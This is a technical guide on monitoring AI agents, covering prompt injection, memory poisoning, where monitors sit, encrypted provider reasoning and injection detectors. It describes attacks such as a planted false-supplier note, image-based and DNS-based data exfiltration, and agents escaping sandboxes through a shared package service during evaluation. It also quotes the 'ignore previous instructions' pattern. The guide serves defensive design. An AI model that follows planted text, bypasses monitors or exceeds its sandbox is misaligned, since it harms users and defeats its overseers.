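# Monitoring and controlling what an AI system reads, writes and remembers

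## What an AI agent reads, writes and remembers, and what a monitor can do about it

An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program, the runtime, runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and see their results. The runtime assembles the text the model receives, carries out the actions it requests and stores what the agent keeps for later. The model only turns text into more text, so its instructions and its information about the task both arrive as text, and it can affect the outside world only through the runtime. A monitor is a component outside the agent's control that watches this traffic and may decide what to let through.

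Suppose a company has a travel assistant that reads mail and web pages, searches the company's documents, keeps notes between sessions and can pay suppliers. While looking up a rail strike for an employee, it fetches a web page containing a sentence that falsely names a firm as the company's approved supplier for urgent rebooking. The assistant stores the sentence as a note. Five weeks later, an airline cancels the employee's flight. The runtime adds the note to the model's context, and the assistant books with the firm and pays it.

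TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a very similar scenario from a threat model by the security company Forcepoint. In Forcepoint's scenario, the planted text was invisible to human readers, but the assistant's text extractor treated hidden and visible text alike.

### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A travel assistant would work in much the same way. When the employee types a request, the runtime puts together the definitions of the available tools, the standing instructions, a description of the working environment and, last, the employee's message. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. In decreasing order of priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The server turns all of this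 into one sequence of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and the model generates a continuation.

That continuation is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "fetch this page" or "pay this invoice". The model cannot run tools itself. As *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the runtime intercepts the call, runs the tool and appends the result to the model's input. The model then generates again, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user. Bolin counts all of this as one turn, which may contain hundreds of tool calls.

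Codex resends the whole conversation at every step, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A sentence that the assistant fetched at its third step is therefore still in the prompt at its thirtieth. Because a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, the runtime compacts a conversation when it grows past a threshold, replacing the accumulated items with a shorter list that represents them. An early version of Codex used a written summary. The current version receives a list from OpenAI's server that includes an encrypted item, which Bolin calls opaque. A monitor inside the runtime could read the old summary, but presumably it cannot read the encrypted item.

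### What the agent keeps, and for how long

People use "memory" loosely for several stores with different authors and lifetimes.

| Store | Who writes it | When the model sees it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The runtime assembles it | It is the model's input | One step of generation |
| Session history | User, model and tools, item by item | At every step, until compaction | Usually one session |
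| Rule files | Usually the people in charge of the project | From the start of a session | Until someone edits them |
| Long-term memory | The agent, or the runtime on its behalf | At the start, or when retrieval selects it | Until someone or something deletes it |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can add to the collection | When a search selects them | As long as the collection holds them |

Retrieval means selecting stored items, usually by their similarity to the current query. For the travel assistant, the company's spending limits might be in the rule file, its travel policy in the document collection, and the note about the supplier in long-term memory.

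The categories overlap a little. Zhang and colleagues describe rule files that import other files, rule files that take effect only once the agent opens something in their directory, and "skills" (packaged instructions) of which the model first sees only a name and a description. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a fresh context window for each session, into which the runtime loads human-written rule files together with notes that the model has written for itself.

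A stored preference can also silently set the default arguments of a tool call, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with persistent state. In the travel assistant's case, the payee could come from the note about the approved supplier.

### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. An email to the travel assistant might contain an instruction to forward the employee's itinerary to an outside address. The model receives this instruction in the same sequence of tokens as the employee's real request. The roles mark which text should carry more weight, but they work only to the extent that the model has learned to follow them.

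Memory poisoning is getting false or harmful content into a memory store so that it affects later sessions. Prompt injection is one way to do this, but the content doesn't have to be an instruction. A filter that looks for commands is likely to miss a false statement such as "this firm is the approved supplier". This may help explain why *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of memory poisoning, found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover it.

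The benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026) reduces the mechanism to two equations. Let $M_t$ be the content of memory after session $t$, $x_t$ the task of that session, and $\tau_t$ the record of everything the agent read and did in it. Then

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $U$ is the operation that writes memory at the end of a session, $\rho$ is the operation that retrieves from it before the next one, and $c_t$ is what the retrieval returns. Memory starts empty. The attacker adds text once, to a single thing that the agent reads in a single session. Because that text is now part of $\tau_t$, the write operation can copy it into memory, and $\rho$ can return it in any later session whose task resembles it.

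Suppose the assistant read the strike page in session 1 and the airline cancels the flight in session 21. The false supplier arrives through $c_{21} = \rho(M_{20}, x_{21})$. A filter on everything the assistant fetches from outside during session 21 finds nothing wrong, because that material is clean. The web page may no longer exist by then. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store planted memories, also points out that the assistant can use a fabricated memory after the original malicious context is gone.

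Ding and colleagues contrast this with an agent that resets after each task. Its designer can reason about one session at a time, because the agent behaves well if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. A successful injection may still do lasting damage, for example by triggering a payment, but the planted text stops influencing the agent when the session ends. With persistent memory, planted text can also influence later sessions, and cleaning the current prompt does not remove what is already stored.

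### Observing and mediating

A monitor that only observes an agent's actions can record them or raise an alarm, while one that mediates decides whether each action goes ahead. If the runtime only logs the travel assistant's payments, the finance department may not find the false supplier until the end of the month, when the money has gone. If the runtime holds each payment until it has been checked, the company may never pay that supplier.

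In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder discussed "compromise recording", or reliably recording a breach instead of preventing it. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get in easily, but the next legitimate user will see the damage. They wrote that computer systems rarely relied on this approach because a clever intruder can undo logical damage, including the stored records of tampering. Observation is still useful when someone can reverse the harm, and when a log helps trace a bad note to the page it came from.

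A monitor that can hold an agent's action and decide later can enforce strictly more rules than one that must decide at once. *Kairos* (2026), which places a monitor on the machine that hosts the agent, first considers a monitor that can only release or refuse each action when the agent proposes it. Such a monitor can enforce only rules whose breach is visible in the events up to that moment, which computer scientists call safety properties. "No payment to an account outside the supplier table" is one such rule. The record often does not show whether the employee wanted a particular payment, and a monitor that must decide at once will then refuse some legitimate work or release some attacks. A monitor that can wait needs a place to keep the held payment, and it has to tell the agent about a refusal, or the agent will carry on as if the payment had gone through.

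### The reference monitor

The usual standard for a mediating monitor comes from a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even if some of them were malicious. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed building on the idea of a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The report sets three requirements:

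- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a check that a program can alter protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements itself.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

A later passage on certification adds that the mechanism must be impossible to circumvent, and many lists now give this as a fourth requirement. Anderson compared Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, against the requirements. Most of GCOS III ran in a state that suspended the memory checks, so the system did not always invoke them. Treating the whole operating system as the checking mechanism did not help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

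Saltzer and Schroeder gave the requirement of constant checking its common name, complete mediation, and stated it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The consequences they drew from it fit agents well. The rule covers start-up and recovery as well as normal running, which for an agent would include loading rule files and notes at the start of a session. It requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, which is hard when a user's instructions and a web page's text are mixed in one context window. It also calls for suspicion of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The travel assistant's note is a bad case of this, because it works as the remembered result of an approval that nobody gave.

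Several recent designs apply the standard to tool calls. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a proxy that runs as a separate process between the agent and its tools and passes each call through four deterministic layers, any of which can deny it. The paper's claim of complete mediation assumes a deployment in which the agent has no other route to the tools. Real agents often have other routes. Bolin notes, for instance, that the sandbox in Codex covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

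A rule in the prompt cannot be a reference monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of agents as operating systems, explains that the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted data it should control, so the data can override it. Anthropic likewise describes Claude Code's rule files as "context, not enforced configuration" and tells users who want to block an action to use a hook, which is code that runs before the tool does. Even without an attacker, agents follow rules inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues tested nine rule-following tasks under eight set-ups, with four runs each. Agents followed a rule to write tests first in every run under some set-ups and in none under others. They never followed another rule, which the file marked as having the highest priority.

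Many production agents use a guard model, a separate model that judges content or actions for the monitor. According to *Tether* (2026), it often reviews proposed commands before they run. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) requires a checking mechanism to be small enough for people to prove it correct, and a guard model strains that requirement. Anyone can read the rule "pay only accounts in the supplier table", test each of its branches and know what it will do with the next payment. Engineers can measure how often a guard model erred on a sample, but they cannot derive from this what it will do with a sentence that nobody has tried. A guard model also reads text that the agent controls, as *Ring-0 by Default* warns, so an attacker who steers the agent has some influence over the guard model.

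*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) goes to the other extreme and uses no model in the decision. Its verdict on a tool call is a fixed function of one string. The paper argues that guard models are too slow to use outside conversational turns, which seems too strong given the command reviews that *Tether* reports. Short rules are also hard to apply to some actions. *Tether* enforces a formally verified policy on agents that work in a terminal, where a command's effects and targets may not be explicit in its text, so the monitor must first work out what the command would do. A rule about supplier accounts also cannot recognise a misleading web page, and if the false supplier gets into the table, the rule will approve every payment to it. Guard models remain in use because they can at least attempt such judgements.

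### Two error rates

A monitor that judges content will make two kinds of mistakes. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags or blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through.

Suppose that 10,000 items reach the travel assistant in a month and 20 of them are harmful. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and a false-negative rate of 10 per cent catches 18 of the 20 and misses 2. It also flags about 100 of the 9,980 harmless items. About 85 per cent of its 118 alarms are therefore false, even though it classifies 99 per cent of harmless items correctly. Because harmful items are rare, even a small error rate on harmless ones can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Stricter settings would catch more of the harmful items but also flag more harmless ones.

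Errors also add up over a long task. If arranging a trip takes 50 harmless tool calls, and the monitor has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly blocking each one, the chance of at least one wrong block is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39 per cent, provided the errors are independent. The damage done by the two harmful items that got through depends on where they were going. A bad web page that the assistant reads but doesn't save can mislead it for one session, while a false note saved to memory can mislead it in every later session until someone deletes it.

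## Listing the paths and placing the monitor

The false supplier passed through four points in the travel assistant: the web page, the saved note, the return of the note to the model's context and the payment. A check at any of these points might have stopped it. Even an accurate monitor can check only what passes through it, so its builders first need a list of every route by which information reaches the model, leaves it or is stored.

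### The inventory

The tools are the easiest place to start. For each tool, the builder writes down what the agent sends, what comes back and what the call leaves behind, such as a downloaded file. The builder then lists the stores, with everyone and everything that can write to each, followed by the standing instructions, tool descriptions, reminders and summaries of earlier conversation that the runtime adds automatically. The machine goes last on the list, because a command that the agent runs can start other programs, which open their own files and connections.

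The travel assistant's list might look like the one below, where a subagent is a second agent that does part of a task for the assistant.

| Path | What passes along it | Who can influence it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The employee's requests | The employee | In |
| Rule files and the files they import | Spending limits, approval rules | The travel team, and anyone who can edit an imported file | In, persists |
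| Tool descriptions | Text explaining the booking and payment tools | Whoever runs each tool | In |
| Skills and plugins | Packaged instructions, such as how to apply for a visa | Their publishers | In, persists |
| Web pages and mail | Strike news, offers, confirmations | Anyone | In |
| Company documents | Travel policy, supplier lists | Anyone who can add to the collection | In, persists |
| Tool results | Fares, receipts, error messages | Airlines, hotels, booking services | In |
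| Long-term notes | Preferences, "approved" suppliers | The assistant, and through it anything it has read | In and out, persists |
| Subagent messages | A hotel search and the report on it | The subagent, and anything it has read | In and out |
| Shared files and caches | Saved itineraries, cached pages, software packages | Any program or agent with access | In and out, persists |
| History held by the model provider | Earlier turns, summaries, the model's reasoning | The provider's servers | In, persists |
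| Tool calls | Payments, mail, search terms, addresses of pages to fetch | The model | Out |
| Displayed answers | Text, links, images | The model | Out |
| Background connections | Address lookups, downloads | Any program that the agent starts | In and out |

The less obvious ways for data to leave matter because attackers have used them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by computer-security researchers, analyses eleven real attacks on agents, including two that needed no tool for sending messages. In the first, planted memories made ChatGPT's macOS app display an invisible image whose web address contained the user's conversation, so loading the image sent the conversation to the attacker. In the second, Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running a simple network test, and the address lookup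 for that test carried secrets out.

The same paper discusses how OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a model-sharing company, during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, but they all used one shared service for fetching software packages. The agents could write to that service, and it could make outbound requests for them, so it gave them a way onto the internet and a channel between sandboxes. An inventory that listed the service as "package downloads, inbound" would have missed both. For every shared service, it helps to ask what it can do for the agent and who else reads what the agent writes there.

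A list made from design documents also needs comparing with what the model actually receives. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code the same rules in a file called CLAUDE.md and then in one called AGENTS.md. Under the first name it obeyed three of the rules in every run, and under the second in none, because Claude Code ignored files of that name. They also found that current memory systems usually keep no record of the input they assemble. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, recommends capturing the exact requests that a program sends over a few normal turns, including one where it summarises the history or changes the tools. Anthropic wants developers to find edits that interfere with the model's reasoning, but the same capture is useful for an inventory. Any passage in it that matches no row of the table points to a missing path. (Testing whether the list is complete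 takes more than this, and comes under "Finding what the monitor misses".)

### Where a monitor can stand

| Position | What it sees | What it can block | What it cannot interpret | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that assembles the prompt | Each piece of text and its source | Any piece, before the model receives it | Encrypted items, and anything the provider adds later | The agent's developer |
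| Proxy in front of the model | Requests to the provider and the replies | A request or reply, or part of one | Where each passage came from, once the runtime has merged them; encrypted items | The company, or a gateway vendor |
| Wrapper around the memory store | Every write and read that uses it | A new note, or the return of an old one | Whether a note is true | The agent's developer |
| Retriever | The query, the matching items and their metadata | Items in the results | What the model will do with them | The team that runs the search index |
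| Tool gateway | Tool descriptions, arguments and results | A single call or result | What the employee wanted; what a remote tool does next | The company |
| Operating system or network | Files, processes, connections | Access to a file, program or destination | The purpose of an access; encrypted traffic | The infrastructure team |
| Model's serving stack | All tokens, including reasoning, and the model's internal states | Generation itself | Facts about the company, such as its supplier table | The provider, or a company running its own model |

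The code that assembles the prompt is the last place where the pieces are still separate. It handles the strike page as a web page and the spending limits as a rule file. A proxy receives both in one request, which usually marks roles but doesn't always identify the site a passage came from. But because the proxy is a separate program, it can cover several agents at once, and a faulty plugin inside one runtime is less likely to disable it.

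Only a check in the wrapper around the memory store can stop the assistant from saving the false supplier. A check at the retriever can leave the note out of the results, but the note stays in the store, where another agent may still find it by a different route.

Tool gateways often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes as a standard way to connect language-model applications to external data and tools. An MCP server offers a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments. The runtime puts the descriptions into the model's input and passes the model's calls on to the server. A gateway between the runtime and the server can read everything that passes between them, including the descriptions, which reach the model before it calls any tool. *Agentao* lists "tool poisoning", in which someone hides instructions in a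 tool's description, among the threats to its own runtime.

The standard leaves much of the security work to the company. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design for agent security published by the network company Cloudflare, points out that MCP's authorisation layer does not define rules for individual tools or their arguments. A valid login to the payment server doesn't determine which accounts the assistant may pay, so the runtime or the tool server has to enforce that. ("Checking tool calls before they run" covers policy engines for such rules.) A remote MCP server also has its own connections. The gateway shows the assistant's hotel request and the confirmation, but not whom the server contacted in between.

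### Meaning against completeness

Suppose the assistant is about to pay the false supplier. A network filter detects an encrypted connection to the bank, just as it would for a genuine payment. The tool gateway receives the account number and the amount. The code that assembles the prompt has the most information, because it holds both the employee's request and the old note and can trace the supplier's name to the note. But if the assistant runs a script that contacts the bank directly, the payment bypasses the gateway, the prompt code receives at most the script and its output, and the network filter still detects the connection.

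In general, monitors closer to the prompt have more context for interpreting an agent's actions but cover fewer paths. Silverlock writes that a network control can enforce a rule such as "this recipient only" when the protocol exposes the recipient, or when the traffic ends at a trusted point that can read it. Otherwise it can only allow or refuse destinations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this a semantic gap, meaning that people state a policy at one level of abstraction but the system can enforce it only at another. Older systems have layers between those levels. For example, an operating system decides which files a browser may write, and the browser decides which cookies go to which site. An agent lacks most of these layers because it turns an English sentence more or less directly into a command.

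A monitor can sometimes work at a level between an agent's individual actions and its intentions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks can break when a button moves, and a rule about intentions has nothing definite to check. The paper describes ceLLMate, which instead checks the HTTP messages that the browser exchanges with websites. Posting a comment has to produce a message that posts it, whatever the agent clicks. The approach depends on website developers supplying information about what their messages mean, which is a lot to ask of every site.

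Controls at one position can cover gaps at another. If the network lets the assistant's machine reach only the tool gateway and the model provider, a script can't bypass the gateway, and the network filter can enforce this without interpreting payments. Silverlock gives an example of an agent that reconciles a company's accounts overnight. A ledger contains planted instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The runtime refuses the support operation because the policy withdrew it before the agent received any protected data, and the network separately blocks a direct connection to the same destination. The example illustrates the design without testing it, but the reasoning is sound as long as the two checks don't share a bug.

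Developers still have to make sure that every action reaches a check. They often write the check by hand at each place in the code where the agent acts, so a place added later can bypass it without anyone noticing. sasylabs' *Securing AI agents* describes FORGE, a system in which developers declare the rule once and a program inserts the check wherever the agent makes a tool call or an HTTP request. Engineers can then verify separately that every action with an outside effect goes to the monitor and that the monitor's decisions agree with the policy. This separation is useful even without FORGE, because testing the policy doesn't show whether every action reaches the monitor. The address lookup in the Claude Code attack, for example, was not an HTTP request, so a monitor of this kind could catch it only by judging the shell command that caused it.

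### What the provider keeps out of view

A company that rents its model can inspect what it sends to the provider and what it gets back, but some of this is unreadable.

The clearest case is the model's reasoning, which recent models write out before they answer. A monitor could use that text to judge why the assistant chose a supplier. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can ask for a summary written by a different model, but Anthropic's newer models return an empty field by default. Several of these models may refuse if asked to repeat their reasoning in the ordinary answer. OpenAI's *Conversation state* says that the company's main interface for developers returns reasoning in encrypted form by default.

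The customer then sends the encrypted items back with the next request. Anthropic's server decrypts them and puts the original reasoning back into the model's prompt. Some OpenAI models can also reuse reasoning from earlier turns. The assistant may therefore be working at its thirtieth step from conclusions it reached at its third, which none of the company's monitors has read.

Encryption also limits what a monitor can change. If the monitor approves the strike page and the page later turns out to be malicious, deleting it from the history can cause the next request to fail. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* explains that the server now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before a piece of reasoning are unchanged. If they aren't, it rejects the request, unless the customer has chosen to have the affected reasoning dropped. Anthropic introduced the check because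 people were editing conversations to make Claude reveal its reasoning and then training other models on it. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026.

Dropping the reasoning may be the better choice for a monitor, since that also removes any conclusions the model drew from the malicious page. However, Anthropic warns that dropping it can considerably increase the number of tokens the model produces. The monitor can instead append a warning and leave everything earlier unchanged, but then the page stays in the context and the warning works only if the model follows it. Checking the page before it enters the history is much simpler.

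The provider may also store the conversation. OpenAI lets a customer send only the newest message and a reference to the previous response. A proxy that reads the request then sees only that message, while the model receives the whole conversation. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default, but that limit does not apply to items in its conversation objects. If the customer switches off storage and resends the full history each time, the proxy can read everything except the encrypted items.

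Summaries cause a similar problem. When OpenAI compacts a long conversation, the resulting encrypted item carries forward the earlier state and the model's reasoning. If the developer added tools during the conversation, automatic compaction puts their declarations into the item too, so a monitor has to record each tool as it arrives to keep a complete list. Vercel's *OpenAI Responses Compaction with AI Gateway*, which documents a commercial proxy, describes the result as the user's messages followed by one opaque item that stands in for everything else, which in the travel assistant's case would include the strike page.

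With Anthropic's models, a customer's monitor can approve more text than the model receives. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes summaries that Claude writes on the server, and AWS's *Compaction* adds that on later requests the server drops every message before the summary. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a related feature that clears old tool results after any check by the customer but before the prompt reaches Claude. These removals could delete a warning that the monitor attached to an early message.

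A company that wants to inspect the summary can write its own. Anthropic recommends replacing the entire history with one summary message, and says this performs about as well as more elaborate methods for most workloads. Keeping recent turns word for word alongside the company's own summary is harder, because the reasoning in those turns is no longer valid on models with the new check.

Running an open-weight model removes most of these limits. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can handle the full reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight models, and advises against showing it to end users. Developers can also attach activation probes to these models, which "Screening text before it enters the context window" covers. Companies that rent a model depend on the provider for checks at this level. For example, OpenAI's guide *GPT-6 Astra* lists "misalignment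 monitoring" among the model's strengthened safeguards. Such a monitor may detect strange behavior by an agent, but it doesn't have the travel company's supplier table.

How much a monitor needs the assistant's reasoning depends on what it checks. A guard model used to infer the assistant's motives loses useful evidence without the reasoning, but a rule that compares the payee's account number with the supplier table doesn't use it.

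### Protecting the monitor

An agent that can run commands may be able to access its own monitor, by accident or because someone has manipulated it into doing so. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as a potential attacker of the monitor, much as an operating system has to withstand any request from a hostile program. The trusted part of the system includes the monitor, the policy, the sandbox and the host operating system.

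If the travel assistant holds the bank's access key, a script can use it to bypass the monitor. In Silverlock's design, each task gets its own credential, which expires with the task and works only together with a second key that the runtime holds. The model never receives the second key, so a leaked credential is useless by itself. Under the usual standard for such keys, the proof that the sender holds the second key covers the type and address of a web request but not its contents, so someone could change the payee after the check and the proof would still be valid. The runtime therefore has to freeze the complete request, check it and then send exactly that version. The monitor's own credentials, such as those for changing the policy, should never be on the agent's machine.

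The agent also must not be able to edit the policy. The policy file and any files it imports need to belong to a different user account or, better, to a different machine. Repeated refusals may show that the policy is too strict and forbids something a legitimate task needs. Silverlock suggests collecting such refusals for a human policy owner, whose changes apply only to future tasks. Relaxing the policy automatically after enough refusals would be easy to exploit, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until the policy allowed it.

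Logs need similar care, because an attacker who has steered the assistant can also steer its account of what it did. The record should therefore come from the gateway, the network filter and the other points of control. Silverlock calls for an append-only log, but notes that this alone doesn't make tampering evident and that the storage system has to provide tamper evidence separately. The travel assistant's log would also contain people's movements and payments, so the log itself needs protection, and recording every prompt in full may do more harm than good.

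### Failing closed and failing open

Monitors crash, time out and receive items they cannot classify. When this happens, a monitor either fails closed, blocking whatever it was supposed to check, or fails open, letting it through.

Suppose the travel assistant's payment check is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it fails closed, an employee stranded at an airport may be unable to book a hotel during those minutes. If it fails open, payments go out unchecked during that time. A low failure rate is not a good argument for failing open, because an attacker who can overload the monitor can choose when it fails.

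Silverlock insists that the service that distributes policy to all the enforcement points must fail closed, because a fault there would weaken all of them at once. In his design, when the agent requests protected data, the runtime releases the data only after every component confirms that it has applied the tighter restrictions. He accepts that such broad restrictions will also stop legitimate work.

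The choice can differ between paths. Failing closed seems right for payments, outgoing mail and writes to long-term memory, because they are hard to undo or have lasting effects. Looking up the company's travel policy during an outage is much less risky, provided the assistant cannot act on what it reads without a working check. Silverlock also allows a middle option, where a task with unclassified inputs starts with fewer permissions. The travel assistant might search for hotels and prepare a booking but leave the payment to a person.

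A rule that blocks everything the monitor can't read would stop many current agents from working, because their providers return encrypted reasoning on ordinary requests. The monitor needs an explicit exception for these encrypted items. It can at least record a fingerprint of each item when the provider returns it and later accept only exact copies, so that nobody can insert an encrypted item from another conversation.

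## Screening text before it enters the context window

When the travel assistant fetches the strike page, the runtime briefly holds the page's text before adding it to the model's input. A monitor running at this point first normalises the text, converting it to a standard form. It then scans the result and decides whether to pass the text, add a warning, redact part of it or withhold all of it.

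### Preparing the text

A page can contain text that human readers cannot see, as in Forcepoint's scenario, so the monitor should scan the text extractor's output. It can also remove passages hidden by the page's styling.

Attackers also disguise text by inserting zero-width characters, or by replacing letters with digits or with look-alikes from other alphabets. A monitor can remove the zero-width characters and convert the substitutes to plain letters. It is safer to convert only the scanner's copy, because the conversion would garble the name of a Greek or Russian hotel. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested three of their own detectors on 405 attacks disguised in these ways. The detectors caught 97 to 99 per cent, but they had been trained on the same kinds of disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would catch new ones.

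Formatting can cause false alarms too. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found that PIGuard, a small classifier from 2025, flagged 24.6 per cent of harmless passages from software documentation. After Liu removed the markup, it flagged 5.6 per cent. Removing the field names from structured tool results also cut PIGuard's false alarms, from 20.0 to 6.7 per cent, while PIGuard caught about as many attacks as before. But even without the field names, it caught only 3 per cent of the attacks when the threshold was set to allow 1 per cent false alarms.

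Many small classifiers read at most 512 tokens at a time, so a monitor that cuts a long page off at that limit never scans the rest. The monitor can instead split the page and use the highest score of any piece, but each piece adds another chance of a false alarm, as each tool call does in a long task.

### Pass, warn, redact or withhold

Most text should pass unchanged. Withholding flagged text gives the strongest protection, because a page that never reaches the model cannot steer it. But withholding also does the most harm when the scanner is wrong, because the employee loses the strike news and perhaps the whole task. This is why Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags even one of its tool results.

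Redaction removes the suspect passage and keeps the rest. *MINE* (2026) describes a redaction method and tests it on questions about documents with planted instructions, using an attack designed to evade it. The model answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly, and the attack succeeded in about 5 per cent of cases. On a second set of documents, the figures were 65 and 23 per cent. Redaction suits the strike page well if the scanner can find the sentence about the supplier, since the travel news around it is still useful.

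A warning leaves all the text in place and lets the agent continue, but it works only if the model follows it. DART, a monitor described below, adds a reminder that identifies the suspicious text. On one benchmark it detected every attack, yet in a quarter of those runs the agent still did not refuse. False warnings can also disrupt harmless tasks. DART's reminder tells the agent to abandon the wider task, and Mistral-Small-24B received it in 28 per cent of harmless runs. The share of harmless runs that this model finished without refusing fell from 97.5 to 75 per cent. A milder reminder to treat the page as information would probably disrupt fewer harmless tasks but also prevent fewer attacks.

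For the travel assistant, a warning might be enough when it only summarises a page for the employee. Redacting or withholding makes more sense when the text could end up in a saved note. ("Deciding what may be written to memory" covers that second check.)

### Patterns, classifiers and guard models

The simplest scanner searches for fixed patterns such as "ignore previous instructions". In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran eight such patterns over 2,250 turns of ordinary conversation, and none matched. But Shire and Kim's pattern-based detector caught only 3.5 per cent of attacks and flagged 23 per cent of harmless texts about security topics. Patterns are good at finding known phrases, but careful attackers avoid those phrases and security manuals quote them.

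A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead, and gives each text a score. The user chooses the score above which a text counts as an attack. Liu tested fifteen of these classifiers on the kind of text that an agent's monitor would receive. AgentDojo and τ-bench are benchmarks of simulated agent tasks that include the tool calls needed to solve each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model, so the results were certain to be harmless, then planted attacks in the simulated data and ran the calls again. A third benchmark, BIPIA, puts attacks into emails, tables and answers about code.

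| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Attacks caught: BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
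| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. The last three use a threshold that gives a 1 per cent false alarm rate on that benchmark. Liu chose these thresholds on the same harmless texts used for scoring, which slightly overstates the detectors' performance.

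A detector's good score on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict a good score on another. PIGuard leads on BIPIA because its public training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but it catches almost nothing on AgentDojo. Its training data also contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. Training on these prompts did not help PIGuard, which caught 52.1 per cent of the tool results carrying an attack it had trained on and 55.8 per cent of those carrying one it hadn't. Training helps when the text has the same form as the text to be screened. Horizon-Labs trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results, and it leads on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

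A guard model can take more into account. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request and a tool result, and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The models caught between 54 and 78 per cent of attacks in the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers did. They answered yes or no without reasoning first. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces ARBITER, which writes the strongest case that a text is safe and the strongest case that it is unsafe, then compares the two before giving a verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", it also lists the words that led to it.

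ARBITER checks users' prompts for harmful requests, so its results don't carry over directly to web pages. Still, this kind of reasoning seems the most promising way to catch the false supplier. All the attacks in Liu's tests were instructions, whereas the sentence on the strike page is a plain statement. A guard model might flag that sentence because a news page shouldn't be naming the company's approved supplier. However, the model must generate extra text for every item, and Islam and colleagues note that earlier reasoning guards did not consistently beat simpler ones.

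### Activation probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The model has to process a page before a probe can judge it, so this check comes slightly later than the others, but the runtime can still step in before the agent acts. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model doesn't have. (Claude Code's own probe and classifier come under "Checking tool calls before they run".)

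DART, from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, follows the hidden state as a conversation grows. Let $h_0$ be the state at one chosen layer after the model has read its standing instructions, and $h_{i+1}$ the state after the next piece of context, $c_i$, which might be a message or a tool result. The change that this piece causes is

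$$\delta_i = h_{i+1} - h_i$$

To find out which changes are suspicious, the researchers collect them from harmful and harmless runs, average each group and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction $u$ that points from harmless towards harmful behaviour. Each new piece of context then gets a score for how far it moves the model along that direction, and DART adds up the scores:

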